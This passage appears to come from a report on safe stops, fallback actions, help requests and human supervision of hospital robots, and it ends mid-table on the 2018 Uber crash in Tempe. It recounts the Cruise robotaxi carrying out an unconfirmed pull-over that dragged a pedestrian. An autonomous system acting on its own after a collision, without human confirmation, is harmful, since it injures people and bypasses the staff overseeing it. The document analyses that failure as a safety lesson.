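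How the robot falls depends on whether its joints lock or go limp. If brakes lock them, it topples like a pole. A uniform pole 1.8 metres tall, already leaning five degrees, hits the floor in about 1.3 seconds, with its top moving at about 7 metres per second. The attentive supervisor in the time-budget example needed longer than that, 1.5 seconds, just to make her robot start braking. If the joints go limp, the knees buckle and the robot crumples. This fall is less predictable, but the robot probably lands closer to where it was standing.

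A humanoid therefore needs its balance control to complete a safe stop, which weakens the separation between the stop path and the complex software. The safety controller can command the robot to sit, but sitting down requires sensors, motion planning and motors to work together. Prather and Keller argue that performance levels are a poor fit for balance control. The levels measure failures per hour, but a robot can lose its balance on a wet floor even when no part has failed. In 2025, there was no standard method for testing whether a balance function is good enough for safety. A step or sudden arm movement that keeps the robot upright may also break the rule against creating new risks during a stop.

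### Collapsing, sitting or using wheels

The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot that weighs 80 kg, the same as the one in the calculation. If a knee joint stops responding, for example, the robot tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, the company's founder told Mint. Collapsing this way reduces the area in which someone can be hit, but not the energy of the fall. A child holding the robot's leg would still be in danger.

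Agility's newest model, Digit 5, is designed to sit down before anyone is close enough to be hurt. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the robot moves aside or stands still when it detects someone at a distance, and may sit if the person comes very close. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* adds that it can also slow down or switch off its motors, and gives its weight as 129 kg. A robot that heavy, with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, could release about 1,100 J in a fall.

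Sitting down takes time. Suppose the robot is 1.8 metres tall, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs 1.5 seconds to sit, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. She covers about 2.6 metres in that time, so the robot has to begin when she is about 4.4 metres away to be seated before she comes within 1.8 metres, its own height. In a busy hospital corridor, it would be sitting for much of the day. These times are assumptions, so a buyer should ask Agility how quickly Digit 5 sits and at what distance it reliably detects people.

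Agility's earlier Digit humanoids had to work behind barriers, but Digit 5 is meant to work without them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) still describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels. Customers won't get early access to Digit 5 until the first half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works among untrained people.

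Sitting and collapsing also require some working motors or carefully damped joints. A robot that relies on its motors to sit can't sit if its battery fails. A small reserve battery for the legs would help, as long as the fault that disabled the main battery doesn't disable the reserve too.

The simplest solution is to use wheels instead of legs. A hospital with lifts, for example, has little reason to pay for legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its robots into a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. A wide wheeled base stays upright without power, so an ordinary category 1 stop works. Dexmate's co-founder told Mint, "It will not fall," though a robot with long arms could presumably tip if it braked hard on a ramp while holding a heavy box high up.

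Researchers are moving in the same direction as the makers. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found growing attention to control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls. Sárosi also found that safety standards lag behind the technology. The ISO standard for robots that balance actively is not due until 2028.

### The incidents of 2026

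The known humanoid incidents of 2026 look alarming on video, but there is little information about their causes. Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. In August, a Chinese robot training for a competition hit a wall, fell on its back and threw off a shower of sparks (Landymore, 2026, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*).

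Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes two more cases. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid, which then approached him and made kicking movements until staff intervened. The newspaper points out that the recording doesn't prove the robot decided to attack him, because the movements could have been programmed or remotely controlled. In China, a robot kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He avoided a second kick and was unhurt.

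Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid robot, though they have an interest in saying so. Nobody appears to have published an investigation of any of these cases, so the cases can't show how often humanoids hurt people or whether a stop function failed.

The kicked remote control still illustrates a design problem. A remote lying on the floor keeps sending its regular signal, so losing hold of it does not stop the robot. A switch that the operator has to keep half pressed, like the one on the hand-held controls of industrial robots, would have triggered a stop when it left his hand. A robot balancing on one leg in mid-kick would also have to end that stop in a safe position.

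### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A fallback action can also do more harm than standing still. In the best-documented case, on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

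| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 6 m further on |

The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then tried to reach a "minimal risk condition", the same kind of safe stopping place that German law requires of driverless cars. The software had misread the collision as a side impact, which, according to Cruise, led the car to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* also lists the car's failure to detect where the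 woman was as a contributing factor.

The car had evidence that something was wrong. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and at 3.8 seconds a wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The wheel spin eventually made the car stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Cruise says the car hit her "unavoidably". Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's finding that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked immediately when she entered the lane. He also recommends assuming that both reports present the most favourable possible picture of Cruise, because the company wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

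The dispute over the first impact hardly matters for the fallback action. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation would have prevented the dragging. The remote staff connected within five seconds, so even a short wait would have let them forbid the movement.

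Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier cases in which stranded cars blocked traffic influenced Cruise's designers. Blocking traffic was a real problem, and a hospital has the same one when a robot stops in front of a fire door. But pulling over is safe only if the robot has correctly detected what is around and underneath it, and a collision is strong evidence that it has not. A hospital robot should therefore stay still after any unexplained contact until a person has checked around and underneath it. It also needs a hand-operated brake release, because a nurse may have to roll it off a patient's foot.

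### Approved exits

Standing still is the wrong response in many other situations, so designers have to plan for each one. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) proposes approved exits for robots whose permission to act ends in the middle of a task. For each phase of the task, someone defines in advance what the robot does if it loses permission then.

A robot can lose permission to continue a task even when there is no fault or hazard. A doctor might cancel an infusion while the robot is delivering it, or the supervisor might close a corridor because an emergency team needs it. The robot usually has a few seconds to end the task tidily, which an emergency stop does not allow.

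To write the exits, the hospital can divide the delivery wherever the right response changes. For each phase, it notes what the robot is holding, touching or blocking, and chooses the shortest movement to a position that is safe without further action. It then decides what happens if the robot can't complete that movement. For an infusion bag, the result might look like this:

| Phase | If permission ends | If the exit is impossible |
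|---|---|---|
| Driving along a corridor | Stop at the wall, clear of doors | Stop on the spot and alert the supervisor |
| Passing through a fire door | Drive on until the door can close, then stop | Reverse out of the doorway, or call a nurse to push the robot |
| Reaching for the bag with an empty gripper | Draw the arm back and fold it | Hold the arm still and call a nurse |
| Carrying the bag over the bed | Return the bag to the robot's tray | Hold the bag still and call a nurse |
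| Bag on the shelf, still in the gripper | Return the bag to the tray | Keep hold of the bag and call a nurse |
| Bag released | Fold the arm and ask a nurse to check the bag | Hold the arm still and call a nurse |
| Any unexplained contact | Stand still, keep hold of any load and call a nurse | Same |

Gill-Lakhowal points out that a safe action can still be unauthorised. For example, when the bag is already on the shelf, the robot could open its gripper and leave without physical danger, but if the doctor has just cancelled the drug, the robot would be leaving a cancelled drug beside the patient.

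An exit also needs limits, or the robot could use it to finish the whole task. The hospital might allow at most five seconds for an arm movement and two metres of driving at 0.3 metres per second, with every protective stop enabled. An emergency stop overrides the exit at any point. The robot then makes a category 1 stop, the brakes lock the arm and wheels, and a spring keeps the gripper closed around the bag.

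Some machines already have built-in ways to exit a task. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the industrial schemes PackML, which defines states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, which defines procedures for batch processes, but advises companies to verify what they cover. A robot arm made for factories might open its gripper when a task ends early, which is harmless above a conveyor belt but could injure a patient.

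The hospital should record who approved each exit and how long a withdrawal of permission takes to reach the motors. It can test the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments. If the message takes two seconds, a robot driving at 1.0 metre per second covers two metres before it begins its exit, so it could be in the fire door when the supervisor closes the corridor. Nurses and engineers should approve the table together, because nurses know which doors the emergency team uses and that a patient may grab a bag that stops above her face.

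## Designing alerts, help requests and takeover

An emergency stop is too drastic for most of what goes wrong on a ward. If visitors block the corridor for a minute, the robot only has to wait, and if it struggles with a stiff drawer, someone may only need to guide its arm for a few seconds. According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026), people tend to avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and costly, so they let a process continue even when they would rather change it.

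### Interventions milder than a stop

Herrmann uses "intervention" narrowly to mean a temporary change after which the automation takes over again. In one of his examples, the braking assistant in lorries sometimes brakes needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch it off there and forget to switch it back on. He describes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it switches itself back on and signals that it has done so.

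He ranks interventions on six levels of mental effort, which he says depends mainly on how much planning an intervention needs. The first three levels matter most for a delivery robot. The examples and the ways of returning to normal operation are suggestions for the hospital.

| Intervention | Example | What it demands | How the robot returns to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and resume (level 1) | Wait until the visitors have passed | Watching, and one decision about when to resume | A person confirms that the way is clear |
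| Temporary manual control (level 2) | Guide the arm while it opens a stiff drawer | Constant attention and practice with the controls | She lets go while the arm is still, and the robot makes a new plan from there |
| Temporary change of limits (level 3) | Halve the speed during visiting hours | Predicting what the change will do | The usual limit returns at a set time, and the robot announces it |

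At level 4, the person experiments, such as by raising a warning threshold to see whether the warnings were justified. At level 5, she changes how the system will behave later. At level 6, she also has to consider side effects on other processes. For example, closing a corridor to one hospital robot may send it into the path of two others.

Herrmann derived these levels from a psychological theory of action and did not test them. The order of levels 2 and 3 looks doubtful for robots, because guiding a gripper past a patient's face over a video link is surely harder than halving a speed limit.

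His automatic return suits the lorry because leaving the assistant off is dangerous, but it needs care on a robot. If a pause expires after two minutes, the robot could start moving while a nurse is still kneeling in front of it. A lower speed limit can safely expire if the usual limit is safe on that ward at that hour.

EU machinery law allows only the first of these three interventions on a remote supervisor's ordinary console. The hospital could put the controls for temporary limits on the touch panel that nurses unlock with their badges, and let nurses tighten limits but not loosen them.

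Herrmann recommends that employees note why they intervened, so that somebody can spot recurring problems and decide on a permanent change.

### How a robot decides to ask for help

A supervisor must watch all the time unless the robot can signal when it needs help. To do this, the robot needs some way to measure the difficulty it is having.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm for robots that learn by imitating people. The robot asks for help when a situation is too novel or too risky. To measure novelty, the researchers train several versions of the control software on different random samples of the human demonstrations. If the versions propose very different actions, the robot has probably not seen such a situation before. To measure risk, another model estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current position, giving less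 weight to later success. Risk is one minus that estimate. A familiar task, such as hanging an infusion bag on a narrow hook, may still be risky.

The supervisor sets a budget for help requests, such as 1% of the robot's time steps. The algorithm then sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that only 1% of the situations the robot has already encountered would exceed each one. In a simulated test with this budget, novelty triggered requests at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%. Together they used nearly twice the budget, so a hospital that can spare only 1% should set the budget to about 0.5%.

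The robot takes control back only when its own proposed action is close to what the person is doing and the risk has fallen below its median. This condition is much stricter than the threshold for asking for help. If the two thresholds were the same, control could flip back and forth every few seconds.

Ten people tried the algorithm on three simulated robots that each had to thread a ring over a peg. Between requests, the participants played a memory game with face-down cards, which stood in for other work. Hoque and colleagues compared the algorithm with two older ones, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, and with HG-DAgger, in which participants watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in. Each trial lasted 350 time steps.

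| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Average idle time of the robots (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (the person decides) | 10.6 | 5.1 | Did not play | Not reported |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

In the comparison with HG-DAgger, people who only watched the robots completed little more than half as many tasks as people who played cards while waiting for help requests. But the study was small, nobody could get hurt, and it measured completed tasks rather than prevented injuries.

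The budget is also a weakness because it reflects how much time the supervisor has, not how often the robot needs her help. If the ward becomes more difficult and the robot recalculates its thresholds, the request rate drifts back towards 1%, whether or not that is enough. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn that fewer interventions may save money but withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

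### What KnowNo guarantees

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system for handling ambiguous instructions. A language model writes four possible next actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a score between 0 and 1. These scores are not reliable probabilities, because language models often give high scores to wrong answers. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide which options the robot must keep considering.

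The researchers first collect N example scenarios for which they know the right answer. For each one they calculate:

κ = 1 − (score the model gave to the right answer)

A high κ means the model gave the right answer a low score. The designers sort the N values of κ from lowest to highest and choose a tolerated failure rate ε. The cut-off q is the value at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If one option is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

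Suppose the hospital has 400 examples and tolerates a 15% failure rate. The position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so q is the 341st value. If that value is 0.8, the robot keeps options that score at least 0.2. When a nurse says "by the window bed" and there are two such beds, they might score 0.48 and 0.41, and the robot asks which one she means. If one bed scored 0.90 and the other 0.04, the robot would go to the first without asking.

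The method works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to land at any position in the sorted list. The right answer therefore survives the cut at least 85% of the time, however poor the model's scores are. (KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cut-off, to be 99% sure that the particular examples it was calibrated on were not a lucky draw.)

The guarantee covers the average over many scenarios, so it gives little assurance about any single delivery. It also counts all failures equally, though a hospital would tolerate a misplaced box of gloves more readily than the wrong drug. The hospital could require 99% success for drugs, but the robot would then ask many more questions.

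The guarantee depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail on a ward. New scenarios must resemble the examples, which they may not if the robot moves to a children's ward. The person must answer correctly. The robot must perceive the scene correctly, so the guarantee does not protect a patient whom the robot has mistaken for laundry. The robot must also be able to carry out its chosen action.

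The last assumption failed when the researchers tested a wheeled robot with an arm in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks, and it asked for help in 67% of trials. Without any help, it completed 51%. A weaker language model, tested on planning alone, still reached the target but asked for help in 86% of cases, so a bad model can meet the target by passing its work to the supervisor.

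*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) examines the assumption about resemblance for a related method. How much reliability falls depends on how far the pattern of the robot's errors shifts, so a change that barely affects the errors, such as starting further from the obstacles, reduces reliability only slightly. Recalibration is therefore less urgent when the wallpaper changes than when the robot starts working with different patients.

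### Help requests since 2025

KnowNo can only ask which action a person wants. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) also lets the robot report that it cannot do the job. The system samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, describes the outcomes in words and has an AI model compare them with the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. After a calibration like KnowNo's, the robot acts if only one movement is left, asks a question if there are several options, and requests hands-on correction if only "none of the above" remains.

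In a test with a real robot arm that sorted cups into bins, people using Yuan and colleagues' system had to control the robot for 6% of the steps on average. The figure was 10% when people decided when to intervene, and 16% when disagreement between several versions of the software triggered requests for help. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step, which favors their system, although answering a question is easier than steering an arm. Their guarantee also assumes that the predicted outcomes are accurate.

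In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) use the robot's progress, rather than its uncertainty, to decide when it should request help. A separate AI model estimates from camera images how much of the task is done. The robot hands over control if this estimate falls sharply, as when the robot drops something, or shows no upward trend for a longer period, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp. On four simulated tasks, the best settings reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of failed runs that triggered a request and the share of successful runs that did not. On a real arm, the new method rarely interrupted runs that were going well, while ThriftyDAgger often did.

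The researchers concede that their method reacts only after a failure has begun, and that the robot may miss grasps repeatedly for several seconds before the method reacts. This delay is acceptable when the robot is handling a drawer, but it makes the method useless when the robot is about to pull a tube. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that in long tasks, an early error may be discovered only when few ways of recovering are left.

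Two other projects address gaps in these methods. *INSIGHT* (2025) estimates uncertainty from tokens, the small units of output that some robot models use to generate actions. It worked most reliably when people had labelled in detail where help was needed, and its results suggest that conformal prediction alone is a poor fit for models that act over long periods. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), the robot learns from past requests whether asking is likely to improve the outcome, since a request is pointless if the person cannot help. It also accounts for the operator's expertise, which it cannot observe directly.

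### Why most alerts are false

Even a detector that seems highly accurate can overwhelm the supervisor with false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose the hospital robot makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are hazardous, and a detector catches 95% of the hazardous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The supervisor would get about 500 false alarms a day and only 9 or 10 correct ones.

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
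- False alerts: 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ 509 = 1.9%

If the robot works an eight-hour shift, an alert arrives every 57 seconds, and about 53 of every 54 are false. The detector still misses one hazard every two days. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

The table compares some ways to reduce the load, with assumed but plausible figures.

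| Change | Messages a day | Share that are real | Hazards missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 1.9% | 0.5 |
| Stricter threshold, which catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.5% | 58 | 14% | 2 |
| Grouping, if false alerts come in runs of ten and real ones singly | 59 | 16% | 0.5 |
| An independent second check with the same error rates | 34 | 27% | 1 |

A stricter alert threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed hazards. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else would catch those hazards, and it may well be for a slow robot with a force limit.

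Grouping alerts helps when one harmless object, such as a curtain moving in a draught, repeatedly sets off the same alert. It doesn't improve the detector, and it can hide a hazard, for example if the console combines ten alerts into "object near robot" and one of them was set off by the patient's hand.

Ranking alerts helps when the supervisor has time for only some of them. Of 50 alerts picked at random from the 509, about one would be real, whereas a good ranking might put most of the real ones among the first 50. The order should also reflect how bad the harm could be and how much time is left to act, because that time may run out before the supervisor reaches the alert. Ranking doesn't help with hazards that the detector missed, since they produce no alerts.

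The second check has the best result in the table, but only because the calculation assumes that its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. That is unlikely when both are AI models using the same camera. A touch sensor or a second camera angle is more likely to add new information.

Sending fewer alerts to a person is probably the most useful fix. The robot can slow down by itself on weak evidence, since 500 brief slowdowns a day do little harm, and call the supervisor only if the doubt remains after it has slowed or stopped.

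### What a takeover message should contain

A supervisor who gets a request may have been looking at another robot, or at nothing in particular. The message has to tell her what she would have known if she had been watching. For a robot that has stopped in front of an infusion tube, it might read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Robot's state | Robot 4, room 12. Standing still, arm folded, one infusion bag in the tray. The robot is in control. |
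| Hazard | Something thin crosses the gap between the bed and the stand. Possibly a tube. Live picture attached. |
| Task | Deliver the bag to the shelf by bed 3. Due in 20 minutes. |
| Available actions | Keep waiting, continue, go back to the corridor, call a nurse. |
| Time left | No limit. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, the robot calls a nurse. |

The first row shows who is in control, because Herrmann requires this to be clear to everyone affected before, during and after an intervention. A nurse about to reach past the arm needs to know this as much as the supervisor does, so the robot should also show it with a light or a display.

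The hazard row should separate what the robot observed from what it infers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated position for the cup, chosen an unsuitable grasp or moved too late. A message such as "three failed grasps, cause unknown" is more useful than a confident but wrong diagnosis. The raw image lets the supervisor see what the software has mislabelled.

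The list of actions has to change with the situation, and for a humanoid it may briefly have to exclude even stopping. Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens developed a monitor called PRISM that alerts the operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely, for example because it is on a slippery floor, holding something or surrounded by people. CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* reports that the researchers identified these conditions in simulation and that Siemens demonstrated the monitor on a robot a little over four feet tall. The warning is most useful when it comes early enough for the operator to move the robot to a safer place.

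The time left shown in an alert should be the time the supervisor has to respond. A robot driving at 1.0 metre per second towards a gap 6 metres away will reach it in 6 seconds. If the robot needs 1 second to recognise the problem, the alert and her command each take 0.2 seconds to travel, and braking takes 0.3 seconds, she has 4.3 seconds. A countdown that starts at 6 seconds would lead her to press the button too late.

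The right wording for a request also depends on who receives it. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes earlier work by Tellex and colleagues, whose robot picks the request that a listener is most likely to understand correctly. "Move the stand" is clear if the room has one stand, but if there are three, the robot has to say which. Other research found that novices and experienced users ask household robots different questions. The hospital could therefore include a fault code in the supervisor's message and have the robot ask a passing nurse in plain words to move the blue chair.

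### How long a takeover takes

The best measurements of how quickly people take over come from driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game. An alarm then signals the participant to take over before the car reaches an obstacle, such as a broken-down vehicle. Researchers measure how long the participant takes to first brake or steer deliberately.

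A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if the situation was less urgent, if they were holding a phone or tablet, if their other activity needed their eyes, or if they had not yet experienced a takeover in the experiment. They responded faster to alerts with sound or vibration than to alerts that were only visual.

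The slowest takeovers matter more for safety than the average. In a 2017 study, Eriksson and Stanton had 26 drivers resume control of an automated car without an emergency or time pressure. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual takeovers ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

A driver who reacts quickly to an alert may still control the car poorly. In a 2013 experiment, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds of warning. Those given five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

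These figures probably understate how long a remote robot supervisor needs. The driver is already in the vehicle, facing the road, with controls she has used for years. The supervisor may first have to find the right robot on her screen, wait for its video and work out which way the camera is pointing. After the Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian, connecting to remote staff alone took up to five seconds. A robot arm touching an object is also harder to judge than a car's position in its lane, because video does not show how hard the arm is pressing.

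Unlike a car on a motorway, a delivery robot can usually stop and wait. If a supervisor took 26 seconds to respond, a robot that kept moving at 1.0 metre per second would travel 26 metres, which is longer than many hospital corridors. The robot should stop wherever standing still is safe, and then ask for help. A slow response then delays the ward's work but does not endanger anyone. Supervisors should take over a moving robot only where stopping would be worse, and for those cases the hospital should plan around the slowest response times it has measured among its own supervisors.

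When a supervisor takes over an arm, her hand controller will rarely be in the same position as the gripper, and an arm that jumped to match it could hit the patient. The arm should be still at the moment of takeover and then follow only the changes in her hand's position.

### Steering through a delayed picture

After a supervisor takes control, she sees where the robot was a moment ago, and her commands take more time to reach it. If the total delay is half a second, a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second travels half a metre past where she sees it before it responds. At 0.1 metres per second it travels only 5 centimetres, so the robot should enforce a low speed limit under manual control and reduce that limit as the delay grows.

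Even short delays measurably worsen performance. In 1993, MacKenzie and Ware had people point at targets on a computer screen with a delayed pointer. With a delay of 225 milliseconds, movements took 64% longer and errors rose by 214%. In 2014, Xu and colleagues tested 16 medical students on a surgical robot simulator with delays of up to one second. The effect was mild up to 200 milliseconds and grew from small to large between 300 and 700 milliseconds. From 800 milliseconds, the students could hardly work. Hospital robots do coarser work than surgery, but moving a gripper beside an infusion line is closer to surgery than to driving down a corridor.

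When delays reach a second or more, operators switch to making a small movement, waiting to see the result and then making the next one, as Sheridan and Ferrell observed with a remote arm in the 1960s. This method is accurate but slow, and it fails if the scene changes during the wait. At such delays, it is better to let the supervisor choose a target position and have the robot make the movement, with its own protective stop active.

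Low-quality video adds to the difficulty. Chen and Thropp reviewed more than 50 studies in 2007 and found that many tasks need about 15 images a second, though some can be done at 10. A camera with a 60-degree field of view shows only a sixth of the robot's surroundings, and at a distance of one metre the picture is about 1.15 metres wide, so a child beside the wheel is out of sight. A single camera also gives a poor sense of depth, so the supervisor may misjudge how far the gripper is from a person's face. A second view from the side helps, provided the console makes clear which camera is which.

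### When the link fails or nobody answers

A robot that loses its link during manual control should start the fallback action for that phase of the task and wait for a person. It should not keep carrying out the supervisor's last command or return to its own plan, since a problem with that plan may be why she took over.

When a lost connection returns, old commands may arrive all at once. A "forward" command sent ten seconds ago could move the robot into a corridor that may since have filled with people. Sequence numbers used to detect repeated commands will not catch this one, because the robot has not received it before. Each command therefore also needs an expiry time, perhaps half a second, and the supervisor should have to deliberately retake control after every break in the connection.

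The supervisor may be away even when the link is working. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car starts a manoeuvre to a safer state, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The hospital robot can enter the safer state first and try to find somebody else while it waits. It might repeat the request with a sound after 10 seconds, call a second supervisor and the ward's nurse after 30 seconds, and after two minutes tell the people around it through the loudspeaker that it is waiting for staff.

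A robot must never treat a supervisor's silence as consent, because a supervisor who has not seen the message cannot veto the action. Sheridan's level 6 allows this, with the automation acting unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

How long a robot waits for a response before alerting someone else must depend on what it is carrying. A delivery robot can wait against a wall for half an hour, since the delay only inconveniences the ward. A robot lifting a patient should call the nurse beside it and the supervisor at the same time.

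## Keeping supervisors attentive and limiting how many robots each one watches

A robot can only ask for help with problems it notices. If it mistakes a patient for laundry, the hospital depends on a supervisor noticing, and supervisors find it harder to stay attentive as the robot becomes more reliable. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate, including monitoring the automation. People are bad at monitoring something that rarely fails, and they lose the skills needed to handle a failure because they no longer practise them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training.

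### How attention, judgement and skill decline

In 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published a test based on the work of wartime radar operators. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small jumps, one per second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which the miss rate rose only slightly. A hospital should therefore expect most of the decline in its robot supervisors' attention to come early in a shift.

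Researchers still disagree about why people get worse at monitoring over time. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani tested 99 young adults and found evidence that, as time passed, they became worse at telling signals from non-signals, more reluctant to report a signal, and more likely to miss one because their minds had wandered. Instructions might reduce the reluctance to report, but they probably wouldn't keep people's minds from wandering.

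Supervising robots is often even duller than Mackworth's test. In a 2013 study by Cummings and colleagues, people supervised simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. But the second-best participant scored only 1% below the best despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session, because he switched his attention back at regular intervals. Supervisors therefore don't need to watch constantly when problems can wait a few minutes, but they still do when a robot is six seconds away from an infusion tube.

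Steady reliability also makes people check automation less, an effect called automation complacency. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants do two tasks by hand while software monitored a set of engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Participants caught about a third of the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch did well, so the risk of complacency is greatest for supervisors who have other work.

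A supervisor may also look straight at a hazard without understanding that she has to act. In a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, drivers spent 30 minutes on a test track in a car that steered and braked for itself very reliably. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a dummy car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond to it. Of 76 drivers who had received reminders or explicit instructions about the car's limits, 21 hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

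A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened people's awareness and their response to failures. The effect on professionals is less certain. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that they did not find this trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in realistic simulators. Robot supervisors probably fall between these two groups, since few are trained nearly as thoroughly as nuclear operators.

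Automation bias affects people even when they have better information available. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simple flight simulation. Half of them had an aid that announced events but missed a few. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took that action in about 65% of cases, although the instruments contradicted the aid.

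Experience reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right in 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right in 82% and 46%. Similarly, a supervisor may be less likely to spot a patient in the camera picture if the robot has mislabeled the patient "laundry bag" than if the picture has no label.

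Some skills fade more than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, while many struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position without the map display or to recognise a failed instrument. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible loss of skill among doctors. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

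### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

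| Time before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", never in the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Labels her a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Labels her "other", partly in the way, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
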